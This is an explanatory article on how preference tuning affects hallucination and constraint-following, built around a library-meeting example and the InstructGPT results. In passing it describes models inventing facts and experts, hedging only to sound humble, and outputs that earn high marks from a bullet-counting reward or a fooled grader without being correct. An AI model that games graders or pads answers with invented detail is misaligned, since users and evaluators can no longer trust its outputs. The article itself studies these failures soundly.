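# Hallucination and constraint-following in instruction-tuned language models: what preference tuning changes

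## The two behaviours and the training stages behind them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of it. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of raw text, then train it further so that it answers requests instead of just continuing them. In this further training, the model usually learns first by imitating example answers and then from judgements about which of several answers is better. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants.

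Instruction-tuned models have two faults that matter in ordinary use. They can invent information, which researchers call hallucination, and they can ignore a limit the user stated, such as a length or a format. Preference tuning, the part of training based on judgements of answers, ought to reduce both, since hardly anyone prefers made-up facts or the wrong length when two answers are otherwise equal. But answers rarely are otherwise equal, and their other differences also affect the judgements. Whether preference tuning helps also depends on what counts as a fault and which earlier model is used for comparison.

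### A meeting note and four answers

Suppose the secretary of a library committee has a 200-word note of its last meeting. Three people appear in it. Amina Yusuf chaired, Peter Lang reported that the roof repair will cost £4,000 more than planned, and Rosa Diaz agreed to ask the council for the money by 12 May. The committee also moved its summer book sale from June to July. The secretary pastes the note into a chat assistant with the instruction "summarise in exactly three bullet points, naming only people in the note". This answer does what the secretary wants:

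> * Peter Lang reported that the roof repair will cost £4,000 more than planned.
> * Rosa Diaz will ask the council for the money by 12 May.
> * The committee moved the summer book sale from June to July.

Here is one that invents a name:

> * Peter Lang reported that the roof repair will cost £4,000 more than planned.
> * Rosa Diaz will ask the council for the money by 12 May.
> * Helen Marsh will run the summer book sale, now in July.

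There is no Helen Marsh in the note. An answer can also get every fact right and break the format:

> * Amina Yusuf chaired the meeting.
> * Peter Lang reported that the roof repair will cost £4,000 more than planned.
> * Rosa Diaz will ask the council for the money by 12 May.
> * The committee moved the summer book sale from June to July.

And it can do both:

Amina Yusuf opened the meeting, and Peter Lang reported that the roof repair will cost £4,000 more than planned. Rosa Diaz will ask the council for the money by 12 May. Helen Marsh will run the book sale in July.

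An explicit constraint is a stated requirement on the form or content of an answer, such as "exactly three bullet points". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the first large test of preference tuning on real users' requests, gives the example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less". A short program can check only some of these requirements. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls the checkable ones verifiable instructions and lists 25, including an exact number of bullet points. Even these checks can be wrong. In one example from the paper, a user asks for an email that ends with a certain postscript, and the model adds it with asterisks for bold type. The program reports a failure because it looks for the exact characters.

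"Naming only people in the note" is harder to check with a program, which would have to recognise names and match "Ms Diaz" and "Rosa" to the same person. For open-ended instructions that simple code cannot verify, researchers usually use a model judge, a strong language model that grades the answer. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) used judges such as GPT-4 for this in its evaluation.

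The invented name is both a hallucination and a broken constraint, because the secretary had ruled out names from elsewhere. If the model had instead invented a deadline for the roof repair, it would have hallucinated without breaking any stated limit. Some writers nonetheless use one word for both faults. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide a user's input into the task instruction and the text to work on, and call a conflict with either one an "input-conflicting hallucination". By that definition, the accurate answer with four bullets is also a hallucination. This seems unhelpful for studying training, because a model might get better at counting bullets while inventing names more often, and a single figure for both would hide the change. It is better to use "hallucination" for the content and "constraint-following" for the stated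 limits, and to accept that a few answers fail on both counts.

### Supported by the text, or true of the world

Broadly, a hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the text the model was given. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the user tells the model to use only the information in a given text and the model adds something that is not there. The report's example is a summary that includes information missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination occurs when the model confidently states something false about the world without reference to any particular text. The name Helen Marsh is a closed-domain hallucination. If the secretary had supplied no note and asked only what year the library opened, a wrong year would have been an open-domain hallucination.

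The standard for a closed-domain task is faithfulness, or agreement with the supplied text, while the standard for an open-domain question is factuality, or agreement with the world. An answer can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose the note gives the library's opening year as 1962 when the real year is 1926. A summary that repeats 1962 is faithful but false, and silently correcting the year would make it true but unfaithful. Similarly, if a Helen Marsh really does run the book sale every summer, and the model learned this from the library's website during training, the bullet about her would be true but still have no support in the note.

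In a blunter example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is correct about the world but a hallucination with respect to the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) adopts the same rule that a model must keep to the supplied context even when it "knows" the context is wrong.

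Not everyone accepts so strict a rule for summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a news article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary and a human journalist's both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues class the year as a hallucination but defend such additions because good summarisers draw on background knowledge, as a sports reporter draws on an understanding of the game. They also concede that researchers have not reached a consensus. The objection is that a reader who has only the summary cannot tell a correct addition from an incorrect one. The secretary's instruction settles the question for names in the library note, but many requests just say "summarise this", and two careful raters may then disagree about whether a true addition is a fault.

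Researchers also define types of hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues (2020) call a detail "extrinsic" when it does not come from the document, and "intrinsic" when the model garbles material that does. Bang and colleagues (2025) use "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the input. Helen Marsh is therefore extrinsic under the first definition and intrinsic under the second. Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factual error more sharply than OpenAI does. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer outdated but not hallucinated, because it agrees with the training data. A confident answer of "Tokyo" would be a hallucination under OpenAI's definition. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators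 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so two hallucination rates are comparable only if the same kinds of answer count as faults in both.

### From raw text to preferred answers

Training on raw text produces the base model. It has been trained only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues a prompt as if it were the beginning of a document. Given the library note and the instruction, it may produce a summary, but it may also produce a second instruction or the minutes of the next meeting, because documents in its training data continue in these ways.

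Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to a collection of prompts, such as a three-bullet summary of a meeting note, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers piece by piece. This raises the probability of those answers and may also raise the probability of similar ones. But the model sees only good answers, and nothing in them shows whether the summary was good because it had three bullets or because it named only people mentioned in the note.

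Preference tuning adds the contrast. The SFT model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. For one pair of answers the reward model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

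$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the instruction together with the note), $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the answer the rater rejected, and $r$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The recipe relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the first answer's score minus the second's. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points more. Training on many pairs raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

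The formula does not include the rater's reason for a choice. Suppose a rater compares the accurate summary in four bullets with the three-bullet summary that names Helen Marsh, and picks the latter because it has the right number of bullets. The training data records only that this answer won. If enough choices go the same way, the reward model can come to score invented names higher along with correct formats. Developers can ask raters about the two faults separately. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists yes-or-no questions that raters answered about each output, including one on hallucination and another on whether the output satisfied the constraint in the instruction. But those labels were used to evaluate the models, and the reward model's loss uses only the comparisons.

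Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The objective is to make the following as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the model gives to prompts $x$. In the second, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In practice, training subtracts $\beta \log(\pi /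 \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. If the SFT model gave the Helen Marsh answer once in 100 attempts and the tuned model gives it ten times in 100, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points.

The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the SFT model produces. Its scores may be badly wrong on very different answers, and without the penalty, training would push the model towards answers whose scores are too high. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the answers varied. It does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so moving away from an SFT model that often invents names is penalised as heavily as an equal move away from one that rarely does.

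The model generates text as discrete tokens, so the developer cannot optimise this objective by differentiating it directly and uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model based on that score. The first RLHF assistants used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact best solution, which ties each answer's score to its probability, and read backwards this gives the score as $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt that quantity cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

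$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before. The first fraction is the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first fraction increases relative to the second, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more weight in each training step. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model in the fractions acts as an implicit penalty; the loss has no separate penalty term.

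The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The probability they lose must go to answers outside the pair, and that comparison does not constrain what those answers contain, including invented claims.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program or a known correct answer instead of a rater's preference. For the library note, a program could count the lines that begin with a bullet mark and return 1 for exactly three and 0 for anything else. The review of earlier work in *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, lists both preference optimisation and RLVR as ways to make models follow instructions precisely. RLVR rewards only what the program checks, so a program that counts bullets gives the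 Helen Marsh summary full marks regardless of its content.

### Better than which model?

A claim that preference tuning reduces hallucination is incomplete without a stated baseline. In a hypothetical test with 100 summaries of meeting notes per model, a base model invents something in 50, the SFT model in 20, a model tuned with PPO in 30, and a model tuned with DPO in 25. Both preference-tuned models invent things less often than the base model but more often than the SFT model, and DPO does better than PPO.

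Comparing a tuned model with its base model measures the combined effect of all training after the raw-text stage. Much of the difference may come from SFT, or just from the tuned model attempting the task where the base model produces off-topic text. A fairer test gives the base model a few worked examples in its prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues included such a prompted version among their baselines. If a developer releases only the base model and the finished assistant, outsiders cannot separate the effects of the individual stages.

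The most direct way to tell whether learning from preferences helps or harms is to compare the preference-tuned model with the SFT model it started from. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of the preferences, because the last stage usually also adds new prompts and more training. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, collected preference comparisons on a larger set of prompts than they used for example answers.

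A developer who has already decided to use preference tuning can compare two methods, such as DPO and PPO, or the same method on two sets of judgements, to choose between them. These comparisons cannot show whether using preference tuning was the right decision. In the made-up numbers, DPO beats PPO, but both are worse than stopping after SFT.

The main question about hallucination is whether a preference-tuned model adds fewer unsupported details to closed-domain answers than its own SFT model does, and whether it also states fewer falsehoods when it has no source text. The main question about explicit constraints is whether the preference-tuned model follows stated limits more often than its SFT model does, and whether any gain on limits that a program can check, such as three bullet points, extends to limits that require judgement.

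## Human ratings of real users' prompts: the InstructGPT study

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers paid raters to judge models' answers to requests from real customers. They called their preference-tuned models InstructGPT. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the base model they started from. The paper lists this reduction among its main findings, but the comparison is only with the base model. OpenAI also rated a model trained only on example answers, and its figures show that this model made up information less often than InstructGPT did.

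### How the study worked

Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, recruiting them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test checked whether candidates flagged the same sensitive passages as the researchers, whether they ranked answers in a similar order, and how well they answered delicate prompts. The test did not separately check whether candidates would notice an invented detail in a summary.

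Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. The contractors wrote the rest. The researchers divided the prompts by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training data and the test set. The test set held 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average.

These requests were quite unlike the usual academic tests. In the reward model data, nearly half asked for new writing, such as an advertisement or a short story. Summaries made up 4.2%, questions about a supplied text 2.6%, and requests to extract something from a text 1.9%. More than a quarter contained an explicit constraint.

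Training followed the stages described earlier. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, so the reward model had several hundred thousand comparisons. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. PPO then used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, and a single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers for all three model sizes.

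Plain PPO made the models worse at several standard language tests. The researchers therefore added a second version, PPO-ptx, which keeps practising on raw text during the reinforcement learning. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the RLHF objective already given. The second part rewards the model for giving a high probability to $z$, a passage of ordinary web text, as pretraining did. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means a PPO-ptx model unless otherwise specified.

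For the test, labellers scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7 and answered the yes-or-no questions about hallucination and the stated constraint. They then ranked all the answers to the same prompt. A yes-or-no label covers the whole answer, so a summary with one invented name counts the same as a summary with five. Under the guidelines, a summary should not contain details missing from the input. If the user pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the model should also not assume that the user can't come this time but is free next weekend. But if the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model may invent any context.

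Labellers had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports in its conference version that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure seems to describe their choices between answers. The paper does not report how often two labellers agreed that a given answer contained a hallucination.

### What the labellers found

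Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Customers had written these prompts for a model that takes instructions, which could have favoured InstructGPT, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

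Ouyang and colleagues give hallucination rates for closed-domain tasks (the 21% and 41% above), but for explicit constraints they say only that InstructGPT followed them more often than GPT-3 did. A bar chart shows the constraint ratings, averaged over the three model sizes, without printed values. The highest mark on its axis is 0.5, which suggests that even the best models followed constraints only about half the time. The chart also includes the SFT model, but the text doesn't compare it with InstructGPT on constraints. The study therefore supports a gain over the base model, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from the example answers.

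One sample prompt from the study illustrates both constraint-following and hallucination. A labeller supplied a short news passage about unemployment in the United States and asked for one bullet point on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. Each had to start with a hyphen and a capital letter and end with a full stop. GPT-3 wrote several paragraphs instead, including statistics that were not in the passage and a quotation from an economist the passage does not mention. InstructGPT produced two bullets in the required form, but the positive one described recent job gains as greater than in earlier months, when according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed.

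The labeller's own example answer also misreports the passage, saying that jobless claims rose from 860,000 rather than 866,000. A single prompt, which the researchers chose for variety, can't establish how often such errors occur. But it shows that a model can get better at a format while still misreporting the text, and that the human answers SFT imitates can contain errors too.

### InstructGPT against the SFT model

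The number missing from the paper's text is the hallucination rate of the SFT model. It appears in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of 27 January 2022 that made InstructGPT the default on OpenAI's paid service. There OpenAI gives these figures:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
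| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

According to the caption, the first two measures come from customers' prompts, and "Results are combined across model sizes." The second statement can hardly apply to the whole table, because the three toxicity figures are exactly those of the 175-billion-parameter models when told to be respectful, so it presumably refers to the human ratings. If so, 0.078 and 0.172 are averages over small and large models, and readers can't tell from the table whether the SFT model did better at every size.

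InstructGPT's rate also differs between the announcement (17.2%) and the paper (21%), although GPT-3's is the same in both (0.414 and 41%). OpenAI does not explain the difference. The paper's figure may pool the plain PPO models with the PPO-ptx ones, or the researchers may have counted a somewhat different set of ratings, but these are guesses. Both figures are more than twice SFT's 7.8%, so the difference matters little for that comparison.

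InstructGPT invented information more often than the SFT model did, and labellers preferred it anyway, apparently because it was better in other respects. But these numbers don't establish that RLHF made hallucination worse, because the SFT model in the table is not the model that InstructGPT was before its preference tuning.

The SFT model in the table was trained on the example answers for 16 passes. The model that PPO started from had only two passes, and its training mixed in 10% raw text. The researchers trained the first model for longer because further passes kept raising its reward-model score and its ratings from people, even though it got worse at predicting unseen example answers after one pass. They also used reward-model scores to choose which version of it to keep, so preferences influenced this baseline too. They did not publish a hallucination rate for the model that PPO started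 from, so the published figures don't show whether PPO and its raw-text training reduced or increased invention. They would have reduced it if the starting model invented something in 25% of closed-domain answers, but doubled it if that rate was 8%.

The raw-text practice further complicates the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues warn that it may make some undesirable behaviours more likely if those behaviours occur in the raw text. GPT-3 learned from such text and had the highest hallucination rate, so part of InstructGPT's 17% could come from this practice rather than from training on human preferences. The paper's chart also shows ratings for plain PPO models, which were trained without the raw text, but again it has no printed values.

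Answer length is another possible explanation. Contractors wrote about nine in ten of the prompts used to train the SFT model, and their example answers to those prompts were very short, with a median of 18 tokens, or about 14 words. Their answers to customers' prompts had a median of 39 tokens. A model that imitates 14-word answers has little room to invent anything. Suppose each sentence has a 4% chance of containing an unsupported detail, independently of the others. A two-sentence answer then has a 7.8% chance of containing at least one, and a five-sentence answer has an 18.5% chance. Two models with the same error rate per sentence could therefore show roughly the gap in the table if one wrote longer answers.

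This is an inference, because the paper does not report how long the rated answers were. The researchers suspected something similar in their toxicity test, where the SFT model was the least toxic and also the least preferred. They thought this could mean that it wrote "very short or degenerate responses". They did not extend the suspicion to hallucination, but the same model gave the answers in both cases. For a user, an invented detail is still a flaw in a longer summary. But if length explains the gap, that would suggest a different remedy, such as asking for shorter answers.

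The instructions to labellers are evidence for the opposite view, that the preferences had a real effect. When labellers produced the training data, they had to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness. In the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, though a much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one if the stakes were not high. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons made with helpfulness first, and a full, useful-looking summary with one unsupported detail could plausibly have won some of them. The paper does not test this. If it is the cause, the problem comes from what OpenAI asked its labellers to reward, and a developer could ask for something else.

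Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of more than 9 percentage points between the SFT model and InstructGPT. Labellers marked 11.8% of the 3,196 test prompts as closed-domain, or roughly 380. If they rated one answer to each of these from each model, the usual 95% margin would be about 3 to 4 percentage points either way. The researchers changed their labels during the project and did not collect every label for every prompt, so there may be fewer ratings, but there would have to be far fewer before chance could easily produce the gap.

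The same 11.8% share of closed-domain prompts weakens the second half of the reading, that labellers preferred the result anyway. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons, but it could have lost every closed-domain comparison and still reached that figure by winning about 83% of the others. The preference result therefore shows that labellers preferred InstructGPT on a mixture of requests dominated by creative and open-ended writing, not that they tolerated or liked invention.

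The study gives fairly strong evidence that the finished InstructGPT models invented more on closed-domain tasks than a well-trained SFT model did. That matters to a developer choosing between the two for a summarising tool, whatever the cause. The study gives much weaker evidence that learning from preferences was the cause. A cleaner experiment would have rated the two-pass starting model and compared answers of similar length.

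### Reading tests with the passage supplied

The researchers also ran their models on public tests with automatic scoring, and two of these resemble closed-domain tasks. In QuAC, the model reads a paragraph and answers a series of questions about it, and the prompt tells it to reply "I don't know" if the paragraph does not contain enough information. SQuAD v2 works in a similar way, with "Not in background" as the way out. The scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt, were:

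| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |

On QuAC, plain PPO scored almost 11 points below the SFT model. Adding training on raw text recovered most of the loss. The smaller plain PPO models also scored below their SFT counterparts, by 3 to 6 points. This looks like independent support for the view that reinforcement learning on preferences made the models less faithful to supplied text.

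It is weaker support than it looks because both tests are scored with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in a reference answer with the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. Suppose the question is about the new date of the library committee's book sale, and the reference answer is "July". The answer "July" scores 100. "It moved to July" is just as faithful but scores only 40, because only one of its four words is in the reference. "August" scores zero. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences will therefore lose points on QuAC without inventing anything, and the paper does not separate wordy answers from wrong ones.

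On SQuAD v2, plain PPO is again far below SFT, but InstructGPT, the finished model, is 2 points above SFT. InstructGPT is therefore worse than SFT on only one of the two reading tests, while plain PPO is worse on both. The 17.2% in OpenAI's table is for InstructGPT.

Mixing in raw text prevented such losses better than a heavier penalty for moving away from the reference model. The researchers tested the heavier penalty on the smallest model, using GPT-3 as the reference. Even with $\beta$ at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuAD v2 and on DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

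### TruthfulQA

Open-domain questions gave a different result. TruthfulQA consists of 817 short questions, with no text supplied, that a model can easily get wrong by repeating a popular myth. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The two main scores are the share of answers that are true and the share that are both true and informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, so a model could get a perfect score for truth by giving that answer to every question.

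InstructGPT scores 0.413 in OpenAI's table, nearly double GPT-3's 0.224, and the SFT model scores slightly below GPT-3. The SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT, so by these figures it was better at keeping to a supplied text but worse at giving true and informative answers from memory.

The scores are unreliable for this comparison. Evans, Lin and Hilton, who had created the test, examined the new models in a February 2022 post. Because human grading is slow, they had earlier trained a version of GPT-3 to predict how a person would grade an answer. Its predictions had matched human grades about 90% of the time on types of model that were not in its training data. On InstructGPT, its scores were too high for both truth and informativeness. InstructGPT nearly always writes long answers that mention some concrete facts, without necessarily asserting them, and the grader counted these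 as informative. InstructGPT also hedges a lot, and hedged answers in the grader's training data had tended to be true.

Some of InstructGPT's hedges were unjustified. It often wrote that whether a claim was true was hard to say because the answer depended on several factors. Evans and colleagues count such an answer as false if those factors do not make the question hard. When they had people grade a random subset of the answers, InstructGPT scored lower than in OpenAI's January 2022 paper, which used the automatic grader.

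The later versions of the paper base their main claim on human grades and credit Evans and Lin in the acknowledgements for pointing out the problem. With human grades, the PPO models show "small but significant improvements" over GPT-3, except for the smallest InstructGPT, which does slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The introduction to one version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but the conference version states only that it does so "more often".

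The automatic scores are still useful for seeing roughly how much a model declines to answer, though the exact numbers may not be reliable. In the standard question-and-answer format, the largest SFT model gave true answers 51.5% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 27.1% of the time, so nearly half of its true answers gave the questioner no information. For the largest InstructGPT model, the two figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. When instructed to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the 6-billion-parameter PPO model gave true answers 92.8% of the time, but true and informative answers only 18.7% of the time. Preference-tuned models could therefore decline to answer when told to, but this one did so far too often.

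This makes it hard to rank the models on overall honesty. The SFT model's low rate of invention and its many empty answers on TruthfulQA could both result from a tendency to give answers with little content. InstructGPT's answers had more content, and some of the additional material was true and some was made up. It is uncertain how much InstructGPT improved on the SFT model on open-domain questions, because its clear lead comes from a grader that favoured its style.

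### Failures that the researchers reported

Ouyang and colleagues also describe mistakes that they noticed while using the largest InstructGPT. They give examples and suspected causes but no rates.

The model sometimes accepts a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and that other theories explain it by the new sensory experience. Only near the end did it add that there was no hard scientific evidence. The model hallucinated these experts and theories in response to the question. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn how to handle them. Their guidelines for the final evaluation did cover false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should reject the premise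 rather than reply that the matter is unclear.

The model also hedges when the answer is plain. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed the ball's weight and the pumpkin's material among the unknowns. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very probably explode. They suspect the hedging came from their instructions to labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. Labellers may have rewarded answers that only sounded humble, and the reward model may then have learned to do the same. The same habit misled the automatic grader on TruthfulQA, which is a reason to be careful with any measure that treats a hedge as a sign of honesty.

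InstructGPT got worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with some single constraints, such as writing a summary in a given number of sentences. The library secretary's request for exactly three bullet points that name only people in the note combines two constraints, one of them a similar limit on length. InstructGPT's better average on constraints therefore doesn't show how well it would do on that request, and a yes-or-no label for the whole answer wouldn't show which of the two constraints it had broken.

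The InstructGPT models that customers used in 2022 differed slightly from the ones the labellers had rated. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI described the deployed models as updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI gave no separate hallucination or constraint ratings for them.

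## How hallucination and constraint-following are measured

The InstructGPT labellers gave each answer two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it contained a hallucination and one for whether it followed the stated constraint. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so most later studies use benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that a program or a model judge can apply. Under some rules, one invented detail fails the whole answer, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Under others, the score is the share of claims that are correct. Declining to answer may count as a failure, a success, or neither. A training method that changes the length of answers, or how readily a model declines, can therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on another.

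### Checking an answer against its source

A checker for closed-domain answers splits each answer into claims, looks for support for each claim in the source, and combines the results into a score. In the library summary that has three bullets but names Helen Marsh, the secretary's note supports the first two bullets. The third says that the book sale is now in July and that Helen Marsh will run it, but the note supports only the date. A checker that works sentence by sentence would reject the whole bullet, while one that works fact by fact would accept the date and reject the claim about Marsh.

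An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, can do the middle step. Given the note, it should return a number close to 1 for the claim about July and close to 0 for the claim about Helen Marsh.

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, uses a model of this kind for its public leaderboard of summaries. Each language model must summarise a set of documents using only what they contain. Vectara's checker scores each summary against its document from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard also shows how often each model produced a summary and how long its summaries were. Those two figures matter because a model that copied the first sentence of every document would have a hallucination rate near zero.

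Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, argue that specialised checkers either handle only short texts or cannot do the reasoning required, so they use general language models as judges instead. Their benchmark, FACTS Grounding, has 1,719 prompts, and they keep half of the prompts private so that developers cannot tune models to them. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. The tasks include summarising, answering questions and rewriting. Jacovi and colleagues removed creative tasks and any that needed mathematics or expert knowledge.

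Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as judges. Under the best-performing prompt for the first two, the judge must label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, as with a greeting. For each supported sentence, it must also copy out a passage that fully supports it. It may use its own knowledge only for trivial points. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim. A model's score is the share of its answers judged accurate, averaged over the three judges.

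The judges make many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on about 400 answers that people had already labelled, and chose the best of seven prompts for each judge. Even so, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that were not grounded in the document. Suppose a model's answers are truly grounded a share $g$ of the time, and a judge passes a share $e$ of ungrounded answers and rejects a share $m$ of grounded ones. The expected score is then

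$$g(1-m) + (1-g)e$$

The first two columns of figures below are the judges' measured error rates. The last two are the scores the formula gives for two imaginary models.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers rejected | Score if 80% are grounded | Score if 60% are grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 87 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 80 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 73 | 63 |

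Averaged over the judges, the better model would score 80, because the two kinds of error cancel out, but the worse one would score 71, so a real gap of 20 points would shrink to 9. The judges also differ in strictness in the published results. On the public prompts, the Gemini judge passed 88.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, while the GPT-4o judge passed 72.7% of them. Judges also rated their own model's answers about 3% higher on average, which is why the benchmark uses three judges.

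The formula assumes that a judge makes the same errors on every model. That may not hold when only one model has had preference tuning. If fluent, well-organised writing makes invented details harder to notice, the preference-tuned model would get a higher score than it deserves.

Evasive answers are a separate problem. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, a model might answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This answer is consistent with the report but names no specific reasons. Zhang and colleagues give a shorter example, in which a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies that it is the capital of a European country. They class this as ambiguity, not hallucination.

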